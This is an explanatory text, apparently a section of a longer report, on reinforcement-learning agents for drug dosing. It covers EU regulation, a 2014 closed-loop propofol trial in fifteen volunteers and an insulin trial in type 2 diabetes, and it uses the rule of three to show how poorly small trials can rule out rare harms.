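The EU regulates automatic delivery more strictly than the US. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest class, whereas the US puts insulin controllers in class II. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation and must undergo assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that EU governments authorize. Software that only informs treatment decisions can be in a lower class, depending on how much harm wrong information could do.

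The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for medical devices that use AI and need such an assessment. These duties include risk management, suitable training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act also lets a system change after sale in ways that its provider specified at the first assessment, much as FDA's change plans do. The duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the EU has postponed that date.

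Neither law sets a numerical limit on variability or on the rate of a rare harm. A dosing agent whose results are good on average but poor in the worst tenth of cases could fall short of the general duty to reduce risks. The manufacturer and the assessor would have to decide how poor those results can be before they are unacceptable.

### Propofol in fifteen volunteers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) used a learned policy to control anaesthesia in 15 healthy volunteers at Stanford. The volunteers' average age was 21, and 11 were men. Apart from their own preparatory work, the researchers knew of no earlier use of reinforcement learning for this kind of clinical control.

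The agent's task was to keep the bispectral index at a target. The index runs from 100, when a person is fully awake, down to 0, when the monitor detects no electrical activity in the brain. Every five seconds, the agent chose one of 15 infusion rates based on the distance from the target and whether that distance was growing or shrinking. Its reward was the negative of the distance, so anaesthesia that was 5 points too deep was penalized as much as anaesthesia that was 5 points too light. The agent maximized its discounted average reward, with no penalty on variance or on the worst outcomes.

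The agent learned from 50 million simulated sessions with a standard patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg, whose response speed varied by up to 25%. Moore and colleagues then fixed the policy. They explain that a fixed policy made it easier to get ethics board approval and would face lighter regulatory demands if it were sold.

Each volunteer spent about 30 minutes at a target of 40 and 30 minutes at 60, with the first target chosen at random. About halfway through each period, the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. An anaesthesiologist started the automatic control, and the clinical team could intervene. The trial had no control group. Instead, the researchers set performance goals that were better than the figures in three published studies of other controllers, and they acknowledge that nobody had linked these figures to patients' outcomes.

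The researchers measured spread using wobble, which is based on the percentage error, the difference from the target as a percentage of the target. For each volunteer, they found the median error, then the median distance of all the errors from that median. A controller that stayed 5% too high throughout would have a wobble of zero.

The table compares the paper's summary with figures recalculated from the volunteers' individual results. The figures cover both targets and are averages, except in the last row, which gives medians.

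| Measure | Goal | Paper's summary | From individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 7.5% or less | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Root-mean-square error (index points) | 5.0 or less | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Wobble | 5.0% or less | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Time within 5 points of target | 80% or more | 85.5% | 76.1% |

The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ. Judged by the individual results, the agent met its goals for typical accuracy but not for steadiness or time near the target. Only four of the 15 volunteers had a wobble of 5% or less, and only four spent at least 80% of the time within 5 points of the target.

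Before the trial, the same policy had controlled 1,000 simulated patients who differed in their response to the drug and received random disturbances. Their median wobble was 3.3%. All 15 volunteers had a higher wobble, with a median of 5.5% and a maximum of 9.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the targets and disturbances differed, and one volunteer had a cold and coughed heavily. Still, the simulator seems to have underestimated both how much the index swings and how much people differ, so a designer who used it to choose a variance penalty or a CVaR level would have assumed too narrow a spread.

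Control was much steadier at the lighter target, with an average wobble of 3.2% at a target of 60 and 8.6% at 40. Part of that difference comes from dividing by a smaller target, but wobble was still 1.9 index points at 60 and 3.4 at 40. Moore and colleagues say this is because a change in propofol concentration has less effect on the index at deep levels, and because the body keeps releasing stored drug after the infusion stops.

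The discount factor may also have contributed to the swings. At 0.69 per step, a reward one minute later counts for only about 1% of an immediate one. Propofol took 2.7 minutes on average to reach its peak effect in an earlier study, so an overshoot a few minutes after a dose would have barely counted against that dose in training. Moore and colleagues don't make this argument. They attribute oscillation in their pilot studies to the delay in the drug's effect combined with the filtering of the noisy signal.

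Wobble can also be low when a patient is in serious danger, because it is based on medians. Suppose the index stays at a target of 60 for 60% of an operation and rises to 90 for the other 40%. The median error and the wobble are both zero, even though the patient is close to fully awake for much of the operation. The share of time near the target would reveal the problem, so a trial should report it along with wobble.

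### When the monitor misleads the agent

Eight volunteers went from the deeper target to the lighter one. The agent correctly stopped the propofol, but in five of them the index did not rise as expected. The clinical team suspected natural sleep and had to rouse these five, for example by calling to them or shaking a shoulder. The index cannot reliably distinguish natural sleep from the effect of the drug.

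The mistake was fairly harmless because the agent responded by giving no drug. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. Muscle activity can raise the index, so an agent might give more propofol to a patient who is already deeply anaesthetized, and too much propofol can depress breathing and circulation. Moore and colleagues also say that their agent could not reliably handle a long loss of the index signal and should be only one part of a more robust system. By the standards of FDA's later guidance, the agent would need at least a tested fallback.

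The paper has no separate section on adverse events. Besides the presumed sleep, it reports that one period ended early because a pump was configured incorrectly. It recommends a study in surgical patients because young, healthy volunteers are unlikely to represent frail or very ill patients.

### Insulin in type 2 diabetes

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof-of-concept trial of insulin treatment. The trial extended reinforcement learning from anaesthesia in healthy volunteers to the treatment of a long-term disease, type 2 diabetes.

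A proof-of-concept trial tests whether an approach can work well enough to justify a larger study. It can measure average glucose and how much glucose varies within each patient, and it can reveal common safety problems. But it is usually too small to show that a severe harm is rare.

### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Suppose a trial treats $n$ patients and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each patient's true risk is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this chance 5%:

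$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no one in a trial is seriously harmed, the 95% upper bound on the risk of serious harm is about 3 divided by the number of participants. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of the 15 propofol volunteers was seriously harmed, the bound would be 3/15, or 20% (18% without the approximation).

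| Patients with no event | Upper bound on the risk | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 99% |
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The bound applies only to the kind of patient and length of treatment in the trial. The propofol volunteers had about 15 hours of steady anaesthesia in total. If the risk is constant over time, 15 hours without a serious event gives an upper bound of 0.2 events per hour. At that rate, about 45% of three-hour operations would have at least one serious event. The true risk is surely much lower, but 15 hours is too little data to show that.

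For insulin, years of treatment are a useful measure of a trial's size. A trial that follows 100 people for three months covers 25 patient-years, so if nobody has severe hypoglycaemia, the upper bound on the rate is 12 events per 100 patient-years. But a longer trial cannot fully replace a larger one. If one person in 200 responds to insulin in a way that the policy handles badly, a trial of 100 people has a 61% chance of including no such person, however long it lasts.

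A label that lists no severe events therefore means little without the number of patients. The rate of the harm under ordinary treatment also matters. If 1% of patients have it with standard care, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a new policy doubles the rate. Few early trials of a dosing policy could be that large. Data collected after the device goes on sale can help if the manufacturer learns of nearly every event and knows how many people use the device.

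Ordinary variability is much easier to measure. If outcomes roughly follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation should lie between about 0.7 and 1.6 times the estimate from a trial of 15 patients, or between 0.9 and 1.2 times the estimate from a trial of 100. A small insulin trial could therefore report each patient's coefficient of variation and time below range, and how widely these differ between patients, with almost no extra work.

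All these calculations assume that every patient gets the same policy. If a company retrains its agent after every 50 patients, 1,000 patients without a severe event do not establish an upper bound of 0.3% for the latest version. Only the last 50 patients received that version, and their results alone give a bound of 6%. The company could also count the earlier patients if it first showed that retraining had not made the policy more dangerous.
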